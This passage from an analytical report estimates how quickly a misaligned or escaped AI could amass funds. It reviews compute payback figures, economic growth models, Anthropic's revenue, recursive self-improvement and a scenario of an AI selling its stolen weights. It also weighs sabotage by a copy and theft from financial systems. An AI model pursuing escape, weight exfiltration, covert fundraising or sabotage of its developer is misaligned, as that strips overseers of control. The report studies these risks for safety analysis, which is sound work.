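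Rents also respond to demand. Asianet Newsable cites a 35% rise in H100 rents between January and October. Kress said on the earnings call covered by Observer that some customers who renewed multi-year rentals of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. These increases happened when nobody was known to be earning $100 an hour from each H100. If GPU owners learned that such earnings were possible, they could charge far more. At a rent of $50 an hour, money only doubles in each round, and $30,000 takes about 15 months to reach $1 billion (arithmetic).

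### Robots

After the GPU calculation, Shulman turned to robots. He told Patel that a factory worker can earn $50,000 a year, and that a robot that matched the best workers and never stopped might produce "a few hundred thousand dollars" of value a year. If it cost $50,000, the price of some of the better industrial robots today, it would pay for itself in "some months". Taking "a few hundred thousand dollars" to mean $200,000 to $400,000 gives a payback time of six to thirteen weeks. In 2024 he put the price at $50,000 to $100,000 and the payback time at well under a year.

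Patel remarked that these were financial returns. Shulman agreed and said that financial and physical returns would "diverge". The financial return on a machine compares what it earns with what it costs, and both are prices set in an economy where skilled people are scarce. The physical return compares the amount of new machinery that a group of machines can produce in a year with the amount there was at the start. When AI workers become abundant, wages collapse and the financial return falls as a result, but a robot can still build as many robots as before.

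Shulman cares more about the physical return because he wants to know how fast industry, and therefore military power, could grow. To estimate it, he adjusts the $50,000 price for two effects. Cheap expert labour and mass production would make robots at least ten times cheaper, perhaps $5,000 each. But rapid growth would raise the capital cost per robot about tenfold. A manufacturer today might spread the cost of a factory over ten years, whereas an industry that doubles in a year has to count the whole cost against that year's output. He thinks the two effects roughly cancel, so a robot would cost about as much as it does now. It would do several times that value of work in a year, so the robot population could double in less than a year, and later in months.

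The calculation still depends partly on prices, because Shulman measures a robot's output by what human factory workers earn. If that wage overstates how much a worker contributes to building more robots, the doubling time is longer. Energy provides a separate check on the estimate. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the best solar panels already take less than a year to produce the energy used to make them, or about two-thirds of a year in sunny deserts. Building new panel factories would lengthen this time, and he relies on future improvements to reduce it to a month.

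Robots would also be scarce at first, since the industry makes only a few hundred thousand a year. Starting from half a million, it takes 14 doublings to reach eight billion, one for each person alive. That would take 14 years at one doubling a year, or three and a half years at one every three months. Shulman's scenario shortens this by converting car factories to make robots. Carmakers produce over 60 million vehicles a year, and he told Patel that the same mass of machinery would make a billion human-sized robots. Until those exist, people would do the manual work, with an AI instructing them through a phone and headset. American industry took several years to convert to military production in the Second World War, but Shulman expects AI managers to be much faster.

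Shulman told 80,000 Hours that some step in production might take a fixed amount of time, however many workers are available, but that he hadn't found a good example. Construction is a candidate, since data centres in Epoch AI's records took a year or more to reach one gigawatt. Shulman would answer that robots could build them faster, but there would be few robots when the first data centres are needed.

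Even on Shulman's own figures, the physical stage is too slow to supply much to an AI trying to gain power within weeks. It is also visible to the public, because converting the car industry requires the cooperation of carmakers, their workers and governments.

### One-fifth of a doubling

Shulman's 80,000 Hours interviewer asked him in 2024 why growth hadn't already accelerated, when the world had so many more computers than before. He replied that doubling computing power has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by "maybe one-fifth of a doubling". That works out to an increase of about 15%, so revenue per unit of computing falls by 43%. In the growth formula, this means returns to scale are about 0.2. He gave the figure from memory and did not name a source.

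He thinks this is because computers could do only a few of the things an economy needs. Companies once paid people to do arithmetic by hand. Machines now do billions of times as much, but nobody pays billions of times those wages for it, because extra arithmetic is worth very little without more of everything else. By contrast, a country whose population doubles gets more of every kind of worker, and its output at least doubles once it has enough buildings and tools. As AI learns to do a larger share of all jobs, Shulman expects computing to behave more like population and the one-fifth to rise to "one or beyond".

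This prediction is about AI that can replace people in nearly every job, and the extrapolation to $1 billion assumes it has already come true. Some evidence from 2026 supports it. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year, as Observer reports, and rents for existing chips also rose. If computing power grows and each unit also earns more rent, total rental income grows faster than computing power, which is what a figure above one means. But one year of unusually strong demand is a poor test of a long-run relationship. Prices per token were also falling, so chip owners gained more reliably than sellers of AI work.

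The historical figure describes the whole industry's revenue, so it matters less to a small seller, whose copies would earn less only because everyone else was also adding computing power. For hundreds of millions of copies, the difference between one-fifth and one matters a great deal.

### An economy that AI may not control

Shulman's numbers are all for a whole economy after human-level AI, in which companies and governments own most of the hardware, and not for money that belongs to an AI. He told Patel that the process would probably begin in a very large company or group of companies, with government supervision and perhaps government money. Those organisations would collect the $100 an hour. The later expansion could belong to "an AI-civilization" or "a human-AI civilization", depending on whether people had kept control.

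He also places most of the rapid growth he describes after the question of control is settled, so it can't be how a misaligned AI funds its takeover. When he moved on to robots and factories, he said he was skipping "the most important months in human history", when AIs either take over or don't. If they do, they might build the same factories for themselves. In the 2024 interview he called AI takeover a serious risk but said it was "not my median outcome".

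Shulman's concern about takeover centres on AI research. In most of the scenarios that worry him, AIs take over the work of improving AI while running on their developer's own servers, which gives them a great deal of computing power without a bank account, customers or a rental contract. This work may also keep them from earning wages, because he expects companies to use AI first where it is most valuable, which initially means making better software.

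Shulman's 12.5 days measures how profitable a human-level worker on a chip would be for its owner, at the prices that hold before there are many such workers. An estimate of the funds an AI could control would also have to model an AI that sells its own labour, receives the payments and buys or rents hardware without its owner's permission. Shulman does not quantify any of these steps in the two interviews.

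## Growth models in which AI income buys more AI

Shulman's payback calculation uses one hardware price and one wage, while economists and AI researchers have built formal models of the same process for a whole economy. In these models, people invest part of the economy's output in computing hardware and AI research, which increases the number of AIs that can run and the range of tasks they can do. The AIs take over work from people, which has the same effect as adding workers, so the economy produces more and can invest more.

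Today's economy can't grow this way because investment doesn't produce workers. A country that saves enough can double its stock of machines, but without more people to operate them, each extra machine adds less output than the last. The economists Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed models of AI and growth, write that AI would let capital "self-replicate". If AI also does research, capital can "self-improve", which makes growth even faster.

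Researchers usually call growth explosive if world output rises by at least 30% a year, about ten times its normal rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, add that output must be 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, so that a recovery from a disaster doesn't count.

At 30% a year, output doubles in 2.6 years and takes 26 years to grow a thousandfold (arithmetic). An AI that reinvested all its income would grow at this rate if each copy took 3.8 years to pay for its hardware. Economists would consider 30% a year explosive, but it is much slower than the growth of an AI whose copies each paid for their hardware in a few weeks.

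### AI workers at $15,000 each

Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model has two inputs: workers, who can be people or AIs, and other capital, such as machines and buildings. Output is

Y = A L^0.7 K^0.3,

where L is the number of workers, K is the amount of other capital and A is a fixed level of technology. If L rises by 1% and K stays the same, output rises by 0.7%.

The economy saves a share s of its output and spends a fraction f of those savings on AI workers. Each one costs q dollars, for hardware and electricity, and a fraction δ of them wear out each year. The number of workers changes at the rate

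dL/dt = sfY/q − δL.

The rest of the savings pays for other capital, which follows a similar equation. Using figures for the US workforce and capital stock, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output grows by more than 30% a year if

q ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000.

They put q at about $15,000, the price of enough hardware to perform 10^15 operations per second, an estimate of the human brain's computing speed. At that price, the economy has to save 20% of its output. Western countries have saved that much in the past, and several East Asian countries save considerably more.

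In this model, the growth rate is proportional to s × q^(−0.7), so a tenfold fall in the price of an AI worker makes growth five times as fast. At $1,500 per AI worker and the same saving rate, output would double roughly every six months (calculated from the model).

Shulman assumes a similar hardware cost of $30,000 per worker, but his figures imply that wealth doubles every 8.7 days, about a hundred times faster than in the $15,000 case. This is partly because his AI reinvests everything it earns, while the economy in the model reinvests a fifth. The rest is because his chip earns $876,000 a year, while an AI worker in the model eventually produces only about $32,000 a year, if investors divide their money in the way that makes growth fastest (arithmetic). AI workers are so cheap that the economy buys huge numbers of them, until each has only about $6,400 worth of machines and buildings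 to work with, compared with about $424,000 for an American worker today.

An early AI that sold its work in today's economy would not face this problem, because its customers would already own the buildings and machines. So the model doesn't contradict Shulman's figure, which applies only while AI workers are scarce.

The model's assumption about wear is more doubtful. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that the economy loses much less than 30% of its AI workers a year, but Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which describes another growth model, cites an estimate of around 30% a year for computing hardware. With losses that high, the economy would need to save about 32% of its output, instead of 20%, to grow by 30% a year (arithmetic). Saving that much would be demanding for a Western country, but possible.

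### Adding research

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy in which AI improves technology. Here output is Y = AK^β, where K includes AI workers as well as machines, and A rises with spending on research, R:

(1/A)(dA/dt) ∝ A^(−φ) R^θ.

The exponent −φ means that ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If θ/φ + β is greater than one, the economy has increasing returns to scale, and its growth rate rises over time. Research on the US economy puts θ/φ at about 0.32, so β only has to exceed 0.68. If a second set of identical factories and workers would double output, β is one.

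In such an economy, the yearly increase in output is proportional to output raised to a power greater than one. If that power is 1.3, a round number chosen for illustration, each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before. An economy whose first doubling took 2.6 years would grow a thousandfold in about 12 years, less than half the time it would take at a steady 30% a year. By the same arithmetic, its output would become infinite after about 14 years. Real output can't be infinite, so some shortage that the equations leave out would have to slow growth before then.

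Erdil and Besiroglu discuss possible limits on explosive growth, including land, energy and regulation. They find that many arguments against explosive growth include no estimate of how much growth a given shortage would allow. They also warn that their own argument applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. They estimate that widespread automation followed by explosive growth has about an even chance of happening this century.

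### When AI can do only some of the work

Both of these models begin when AI can replace workers in general. Tom Davidson studied the period before that in his 2023 "compute-centric" model of takeoff. The model measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software. AI trained with more effective compute can do a larger share of tasks. Davidson used the term "FLOP gap" for the difference between the effective compute at which AI starts to have a large economic effect and the amount needed to automate everything.

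*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the computing power used for leading training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the amount needed for the same performance to about a third each year. Together these trends multiply effective compute by about 13.5 a year. If full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first large economic effects, that growth would close the gap in about three and a half years (this report's calculation).

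Davidson's model adds feedback to these trends. Better software lets the same chips do more AI research, and this research produces better software. According to *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, his median estimate was 2.9 years to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. The main uncertainties are how wide the gap is between these two levels of AI and whether the feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress.

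This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Companies might take much longer to adopt it, and an AI that went from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in ten months would not necessarily have earned anything in that time.

### GATE

Epoch AI borrowed the FLOP gap for GATE, its model of how AI automation affects the world economy. GATE's users choose the inputs, which include the effective compute needed for full automation, the width of the gap, the returns to research and the cost of expanding hardware production quickly. The model then calculates how much the world should invest and how fast output grows. Its central equation for effective compute, C, is

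dC/dt = C(dS/dt)/S − δC + IHS,

where S is the efficiency of software, I is spending on new hardware after allowing for the extra cost of rapid expansion, H is the computing power that a dollar buys, and δ is the fraction of hardware lost each year. The first term is the gain from better software, which makes every existing chip more useful. Better chip designs appear only in the last term because they help only when somebody buys new chips.

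Effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can automate. Once it passes the lower end of the FLOP gap, each tenfold increase automates an equal share of the tasks that were left at the start, or a fifth of them if the gap is 100,000-fold. The remaining compute runs "digital workers" on the automated tasks, which raises output, and some of the additional output pays for more compute.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) were surprised by how early growth accelerated in GATE. With the model's default settings, annual growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it reaches 30% when AI has automated 50–70%. They had expected the remaining human tasks to hold growth back more. Economists call this limit a Baumol effect. For example, if lawyers work ten times faster but courts don't, clients still wait for the courts.

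GATE sets the strength of this effect with a parameter that is −0.65 by default. In the standard economic formula for this parameter, unlimited AI labour on 30% of tasks would raise the economy's total labour input about 2.5-fold if all workers moved to the other 70%. The increase would be 5.8-fold at 50% of tasks and almost 350-fold at 90% (arithmetic). Even partial automation therefore allows a large rise in output, but the rise ends if AI stops learning to do new tasks, because people still have to do the remaining ones.

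Potlogea and Ho then added three pessimistic assumptions to GATE: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors don't know whether AI will ever automate more than 30% of tasks, and people who lose their work to AI can't move to other tasks. Even with these changes, output grew by 12% a year at 40% automation, and growth became explosive around full automation.

Physical production limits growth too. In GATE, chips cost more when the world tries to expand its total supply quickly. For example, with an adjustment time of one year and a cost exponent of three, both made up for this example, the calculated price of new chips is 2.3 times normal if the world doubles its stock in a year and 44 times normal if it buys ten times its existing stock in a year. The increase depends on total purchases, so a small buyer pays the normal price when the world's supply isn't expanding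 quickly.

GATE's investment figures are far higher than what people actually invest. Potlogea and Ho report that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or about a quarter of world output. The Stargate data-centre project, then one of the largest commitments, was worth $500 billion. When they adjusted the model for research benefits and investor uncertainty, its investment fell to about 15% of world output, and they could not fully explain the remaining difference. They also called its default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. GATE is a reasonable guide to which assumptions produce fast growth, but a poor guide to when that growth will happen.

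Other models give much lower figures. RAND, a policy research organisation, compared a world of fully autonomous AI workers with one in which AI only assists people. Autonomous AI added an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. If growth were 2% without it, output would still take about 12 years to double (our calculation). RAND considers its estimate an upper bound on the benefits because it assumes that the AI is safe and is deployed successfully. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that published forecasts of additional annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%.

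### An economy that builds its own workers

MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, argue that an "industrial explosion" would probably follow once AI could do research. They say the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AIs can do is growing over 500 times faster than the human total. They expect that once AI's share becomes large, a century of technological progress will happen in less than ten years, and industry will then expand rapidly.

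Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how quickly industry could expand even without new technology. Binder, who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment and buildings each industry owns. He assumed that robots do all the work and calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself.

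If an economy had only one industry, its growth rate would be its yearly output after replacing worn-out equipment, multiplied by the share of output it reinvests, and divided by the value of everything it needs to produce that output. Binder's calculation does the same for hundreds of industries at once, while ensuring that each has enough inputs, such as electricity for steelmakers and steel for machine makers.

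He found that a fully automated economy could double about once a year. If it reinvested half its output and people consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. At present costs, avoiding fossil fuels would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

A doubling time of one year is compatible with Binder's estimate that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks. The six-week figure counts only the price of the robot, which also needs a factory, machine tools, materials and power. If the whole industrial economy reinvests everything and doubles once a year, its payback time is about 17 months (arithmetic). Robots and computer chips are such a small part of the total that making them ten times more expensive hardly changes the growth rate.

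Existing factories would also have to build the first robots. Binder estimates that if human-level AI arrived today, total production would take several years to double, while electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. In the meantime, investors would bid up the price of machinery and construction work, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheap. The main bottleneck at this stage would be the shortage of robots and of the machine tools needed to make more.

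The table converts the models' growth rates into time. All the thousandfold figures are arithmetic and assume a constant growth rate.

| Model and assumptions | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE with all three pessimistic changes, 40% of tasks automated | 12% | 6.1 years | 61 years |
| GATE with default settings, 30% of tasks automated | 20% | 3.8 years | 38 years |
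| Erdil and Besiroglu, $15,000 per AI worker, 20% of output saved | 30% | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| GATE with default settings, 50–70% of tasks automated | 30% | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| Binder, half of output reinvested | 52% | 20 months | 17 years |
| Binder, all output reinvested | 100% | 1 year | 10 years |

Even the fastest of these economies takes a decade to grow a thousandfold. In models where growth keeps accelerating, this could happen sooner, but the first doublings still take years.

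### What share of output an AI would control

None of these models estimates how much money a misaligned AI could control. GATE has a single decision-maker, a planner who divides the world's output between consumption and investment for everyone's benefit. *GATE* notes that the model has no competing companies and can't calculate prices or wages. Nobody in it could get rich at someone else's expense. Erdil and Besiroglu's model has one saving rate for the whole economy and doesn't specify who owns the AI workers.

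To estimate an AI's funds from total output, one has to assume what share the AI receives, and this assumption matters far more than the growth rate. Suppose an AI starts with $1 million in an economy growing by 30% a year. If its share of the world's wealth stays the same, it reaches $1 billion after about 26 years. To reach $1 billion in six months, it would have to increase its share almost 900-fold, because the economy grows by only 14% in that time. Even if the economy doubled every year, the AI would have to increase its share about 700-fold.

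Growth would also increase the amount an AI could divert, in the way Karnofsky's copies might. But the growth models are no basis for assuming that the AI would get a hundredth of the additional output rather than a ten-thousandth, or nothing.

A small AI business could also grow much faster than the economy because it can take customers from other businesses and buy hardware without raising the world price. We can infer little about how long it could keep this up from the models' limits on growth in total output.

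### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic is a real example of how fast an AI business can grow. The company says its annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026, doubling about every three months. SemiAnalysis puts the figure at $9 billion for the end of 2025, which suggests that growth sped up, from doubling about every four months in 2025 to about every two months in early 2026 (our calculation).

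If a business with $1 million in revenue doubled it every three months, it would reach $1 billion after two and a half years. That growth rate is four times that of Binder's fully automated economy, but about a tenth of the rate implied by Shulman's 300-hour payback time.

The comparison is generous to a misaligned AI in several ways. Anthropic has to pay for staff and computing out of its revenue before it can reinvest what is left. It also had money from outside investors, so it could expand before customer revenue covered the cost. And it is a legal company that can sign contracts, open bank accounts and show customers a record of past work. An AI acting without its owner's permission would have to do without these advantages or find people willing to provide them.

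On the other hand, Anthropic has expenses that an escaped AI might avoid, such as training new models. It may also have grown more slowly than demand allowed, since computing power was scarce in 2026. Its growth therefore isn't a strict upper limit, but it does show that AI revenue can grow far faster than total output, at least for a while. World output, at $100 trillion a year, is about 2,100 times Anthropic's May revenue. If that revenue doubled every three months, it would match world output after slightly more than 11 doublings, or in less than three years (arithmetic). Growth must slow well before then, unless the economy expands enormously.

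The revenue figure also doesn't show how much of the growth came from spending AI income on more AI. Anthropic's customers could have paid more because there were more copies of Claude, because each copy was better, or because more businesses had learned how to use it. Only some of that extra revenue came from hardware bought with earlier revenue.

### Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

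An AI can also become more productive without buying hardware, by improving the software it runs on. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether such improvements were strong enough to produce a self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as one that continues even if the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute stay fixed.

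Their basic condition has three parts. Call r the percentage by which the pace of algorithmic improvement changes when algorithms are already 1% more efficient. This covers whether new ideas build on old ones or become harder to find. Then let n be the percentage by which the same 1% gain in efficiency improves AI capabilities, and m the percentage by which a 1% improvement in capabilities speeds up the search for better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

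r + mn > 1.

In an invented example, r is 0.4, n is 0.5 and m is 0.8, so the total is 0.8 and progress gradually slows. If m rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. A single bottleneck can therefore stop the acceleration. For instance, AI might write code very quickly but have to wait for scarce chips to test it on, which would keep m low.

Cunningham and colleagues applied the condition to real systems by measuring capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for comparing AI models. They calculated that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive to meet the condition. They estimated from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the actual gain had been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, but appear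 to be getting stronger.

This is weak evidence against an acceleration in the near future. The estimate is only 40% below the threshold, and both numbers are rough. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, writing for METR in July 2026, described the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They also asked AI companies to publish more data, including how fast algorithms improve inside the companies and how much of the research AI does.

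A later paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates two kinds of progress that a single measure of AI labour combines. AI can learn to do more kinds of research tasks, or it can do the same tasks with less computing. The distinction matters because some models let enough weak researchers replace a brilliant one. In one such model, some number of first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, which the paper calls implausible. The same objection applies to income, because an AI that can't do a well-paid job still can't do it when ten times as many copies are running.

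Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the software loop with the loop through money. In their model, better AI raises economic output, and part of the extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth became infinite within six years. Growth can't literally become infinite, a caveat that also applies to Erdil and Besiroglu's accelerating economy, but the result shows that a small amount of automation elsewhere may be enough for explosive growth if AI research is fully automated.

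Faster AI research might not produce much income. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. An AI could become extremely good at making training code run faster without getting much better at selling software, running a factory or managing customers. Its developer would benefit, because the same hardware could train better models. But an AI trying to amass its own money would still need to do work that someone outside the company would pay for.

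## Stolen model weights and stolen money

In the estimates so far, an AI earns its money over months or years. It might also get a large sum at once, by stealing or by selling something valuable. The most valuable thing an escaped AI could sell is probably a copy of its own model weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with this file and enough hardware can run the model.

*Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) estimates what a stolen copy of an AI's weights would be worth. Mark Xu wrote the post for LessWrong after interviewing Carl Shulman, two years before Shulman gave his payback figures. They imagine a company called Alpha that spends $1 trillion on training an AI called Alice, which then uploads a copy of itself to the internet. Xu and Shulman doubt the usual argument that the escaped copy would win because it avoids the "alignment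 tax", the extra cost of making an AI do what its owner wants. Alpha starts with between a hundred and a million times Alice's resources, so the tax would have to be very large for Alice to catch up. But this comparison leaves out what Alice's weights would be worth to one of Alpha's competitors.

### The price of the weights

Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on models like Alice is worth one to three times Alice's training cost. If a rival called Beta gets the weights, price competition halves total profit and Beta wins 10% to 50% of the market.

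The weights are worth $1 trillion × ½ × 10%, or $50 billion, to Beta at the low end and $3 trillion × ½ × 50%, or $750 billion, at the high end. The post gives a range of $50 billion to $1.5 trillion. Its top figure is twice what the inputs produce, apparently because it omits the halving that the bottom figure includes. Xu and Shulman mention that Beta might enlarge the market, for instance by selling in countries that Alpha can't serve. That could justify a higher figure, but they don't say how much the market would grow.

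The multiple of one to three comes from an argument about investors. If everybody could see that a training run would return 30 times its cost, somebody would have paid for a similar run earlier, and companies would have bid up chip prices and researchers' pay until such a large return was no longer available. Xu and Shulman think a return of three times the cost could persist despite this competition, but not 30. They quote Paul Christiano's argument that if someone can raise a given sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform it.

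The corrected range for the value is 5% to 75% of what the developer spent on training. That works out to $50 million to $750 million for a model that cost $1 billion, and $5 billion to $75 billion for one that cost $100 billion, Cotra's limit for 2040.

Xu and Shulman conclude that an escaped AI would carry "a non-trivial fraction of the world's wealth". The $750 billion in their own example falls short of that, at less than 1% of a year's world output. Their conclusion follows only if companies are already spending a large part of the world's wealth on training, which Xu and Shulman expect if investors foresee that AI will produce most economic output. If human-level AI takes investors by surprise, its training cost is a poor guide to its value.

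The range is also the most that Beta could gain, and it would pay less for several reasons. Beta could train its own model instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that better methods cut the computing power needed to about a third of the previous year's level each year. If so, at that rate, matching a $1 trillion model would cost about $330 billion after one year and $110 billion after two. Xu and Shulman point out, however, that hardware might have become more expensive in the meantime.

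Another problem is that Alice can copy the file. Beta would pay much less if it suspected that a third company would have the same weights next month, and Alice can't easily prove that she won't sell them again.

Alpha would also lose more from the sale than Beta would gain. In the low case, Alpha's monopoly is worth $1 trillion. After the sale, the market is worth $500 billion and Alpha keeps 90% of it, so Alpha loses $550 billion while Beta gains $50 billion. In the high case, Alpha loses $2.25 trillion and Beta gains $750 billion (calculated). Alpha would have good reason to spend heavily on lawyers and lobbyists to stop the sale, or to pay Beta to refuse it.

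### The hedge-fund analogy

Xu and Shulman use the example of a hedge fund to explain why counting money can be misleading. The fund has $1 trillion and trades on secret strategies. An employee with $100 million, 10,000 times less than the fund, goes rogue. They write that even if unethical business practices gave the employee "a 2x higher yearly growth rate" than the fund, catching up would take 13 years.

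That is correct if the employee's wealth doubles every year relative to the fund's, since a 10,000-fold increase takes 13.3 doublings. A commenter called Hoagy understood the growth rate as an investment return and calculated that an employee earning 10% a year would take 189 years to catch up with a fund earning 5%. The exact answer is 198 years, because the employee gains about 4.8% on the fund each year (1.10/1.05 = 1.048). To catch up in 13 years, the employee would have to earn 110% a year.

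The two readings agree if the fund doubles every year, which is about as fast as Binder's fully automated economy grows. An employee whose money grew at twice that rate would quadruple it every year and catch up in 13 years. If the fund instead doubled about every three months, as Anthropic's revenue has, the employee would catch up in 3.3 years. In either case, by simple arithmetic, each fortune would then be $10,000 trillion, or a hundred times world output, so growth would have to slow long before the employee caught up.

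Hoagy also noted that an investor can grow much faster by attracting other people's money, citing BlackRock, which manages trillions of dollars for clients. An AI that was very good at investing might attract clients too, but clients limit what a manager can buy and can withdraw their money, so little of this money would count as controlled funds.

The analogy is meant to show that the employee has something more valuable than $100 million. Someone who knows the fund's strategies might leave with closer to 10% of its value than 0.01%, and could sell that knowledge to other funds. For a $1 trillion fund, 10% is $100 billion. By simple arithmetic, an employee with that much money would need 3.3 years to catch up if their money doubled relative to the fund's every year, or about 50 years if they earned 10% a year and the fund earned 5%. So whether a rogue employee or an escaped AI gets rich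 quickly depends much more on completing one sale than on its rate of return afterwards.

### Price competition

Ben Pace, another commenter, doubted that competition would only halve profits, because two sellers can keep undercutting each other until the price falls to the cost of production. Xu agreed that perfect competition should push the price down to the cost of producing one more unit, which is very low for software. But he wasn't sure what happens in practice when a monopoly ends, and said he had looked briefly for data and found none.

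Standard economic theory allows almost any answer to how much competition would reduce profits. If two identical companies each decide how much to produce and demand is linear, their combined profit is eight-ninths of a monopolist's. If they each set a price instead, and either could serve every customer, they make no profit. AI companies are closer to the first case when chips are scarce, because there is no point in cutting prices to attract customers they can't serve. But token prices fell by nearly 60% in about six months even though computing was scarce in 2026. It is reasonable to guess that profits would halve, but there is no evidence for that figure.

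The table shows how the value of Alice's weights changes with this assumption. All of it is arithmetic from Xu and Shulman's other inputs.

| Effect of competition on total profit | Lowest value to Beta | Highest value to Beta |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction | $100 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Falls by half | $50 billion | $750 billion |
| Falls by 90% | $10 billion | $150 billion |

Even with a 90% reduction, the weights are worth $10 billion, so Pace's objection lowers the estimate but doesn't refute it. A bigger problem is the assumption that Alpha has a monopoly. OpenAI and Anthropic already compete, so a company that bought the weights of either one's best model would enter a market where competition already puts pressure on prices.

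### Resources as the wrong measure

Other commenters objected to measuring an AI's power by its resources at all. Donald Hobson wrote that the comparison between Alice and Alpha assumes that an agent can only increase its resources slowly, by reinvesting them, and that a rich company can survive sabotage by a much poorer opponent. He thought both were clearly false. Money that belongs to a company on paper can benefit somebody else, or a thief can take it. He added that a takeover might depend on developing a technology such as self-replicating nanotechnology first, which might need only insight and ordinary laboratory equipment.

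Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, agreed. He compared Alice to Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, whose small forces defeated far larger ones in the sixteenth century. He also pointed out that Alpha still has a copy of Alice, which might refuse to work or quietly undermine the company. Perhaps no amount of money would make that copy serve Alpha fully. The two sides also need different things to win. Alpha has to protect a business and obey the law, while Alice might benefit from a catastrophe that left everyone else poorer.

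These are good arguments against concluding that an AI is harmless because it is poor, but they don't support any particular estimate of how fast it could get rich. If Alice could win through sabotage or a new technology, she would need less money, and how quickly she earned it would matter less. Hobson's remark about theft does describe a fast way to get money, and there are figures for how much thieves have taken.

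### Completing the sale

Xu and Shulman don't say how Alice would sell her weights or how long the sale would take. Very few organisations have both the hardware to run a model that cost $1 trillion to train and $50 billion to pay for it. The $50 billion price is slightly more than Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026.

Beta could probably check what it was buying within days, since Alice could demonstrate her abilities by doing some work. Raising the money would take longer, because the price reflects profits that Beta expects to earn over several years, and Beta would have to borrow or sell shares to pay it all at once. Lenders and shareholders would want to know what the money was for, and to answer honestly, Beta would have to say that it was buying stolen property and that Alpha would sue. A government might find the money faster and worry less about lawsuits, but it might also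 take the file without paying.

Both sides would have reason to fear being cheated. If Beta paid first, it might get nothing, and if Alice delivered first, she could hardly go to court to collect the money. They could exchange payments for work in stages, but then most of the money would arrive late. If Beta paid $50 billion in 60 equal monthly instalments, Alice would have about $830 million after the first month. That is still a lot of money, but a much smaller advantage than the published range suggests.

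Alice might gain more from the sale in hardware than in money, because Beta would be running copies of a misaligned AI in its data centres, as Alpha did. Beta would know this, and Xu and Shulman list distrust of a rogue AI among the reasons its market share might be small. Alice could also skip the sale, rent computers and sell her own work, just as the employee in the analogy could start a fund. She would face the same payback times and shortages of customers as the AIs in the earlier estimates.

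### A $3 billion theft

Shah and colleagues (2022) describe a scenario in which copies of an AI break into financial systems "to steal billions of dollars" and use the money for bribes. Nobody calculated this figure from what an AI could steal. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, included the scenario in a report on how people might lose control of AI. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12, including this one, were specific enough for them to estimate the economic damage.

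Stix and colleagues value this scenario at $3 billion, with a range of $2 billion to $5 billion. They chose these figures as a conservative interpretation of the word "billions". They didn't consider which accounts the AI could reach, how much money was in them or how long the theft would take.

The $3 billion figure is precise enough for the report to compare the severity of very different scenarios on a single graph. The report values human extinction at $543.5 trillion, so it makes little difference whether the theft costs $2 billion or $5 billion. But the figure measures damage to the victims, not money the AI would control. It also conflicts with a footnote, which says that the least costly scenario on the graph has an impact of $30 billion, ten times the value of the theft. The $3 billion therefore serves only to place one scenario on the graph and is not evidence of how much an AI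 could steal.

### Simulated thefts from smart contracts

Better evidence comes from experiments in which AI agents try to steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and pay it out automatically. These programs run on a blockchain, the shared public record behind a cryptocurrency. Because their code and balances are public, researchers can copy a contract into a simulation, where no real money is at stake, and measure how much an agent takes.

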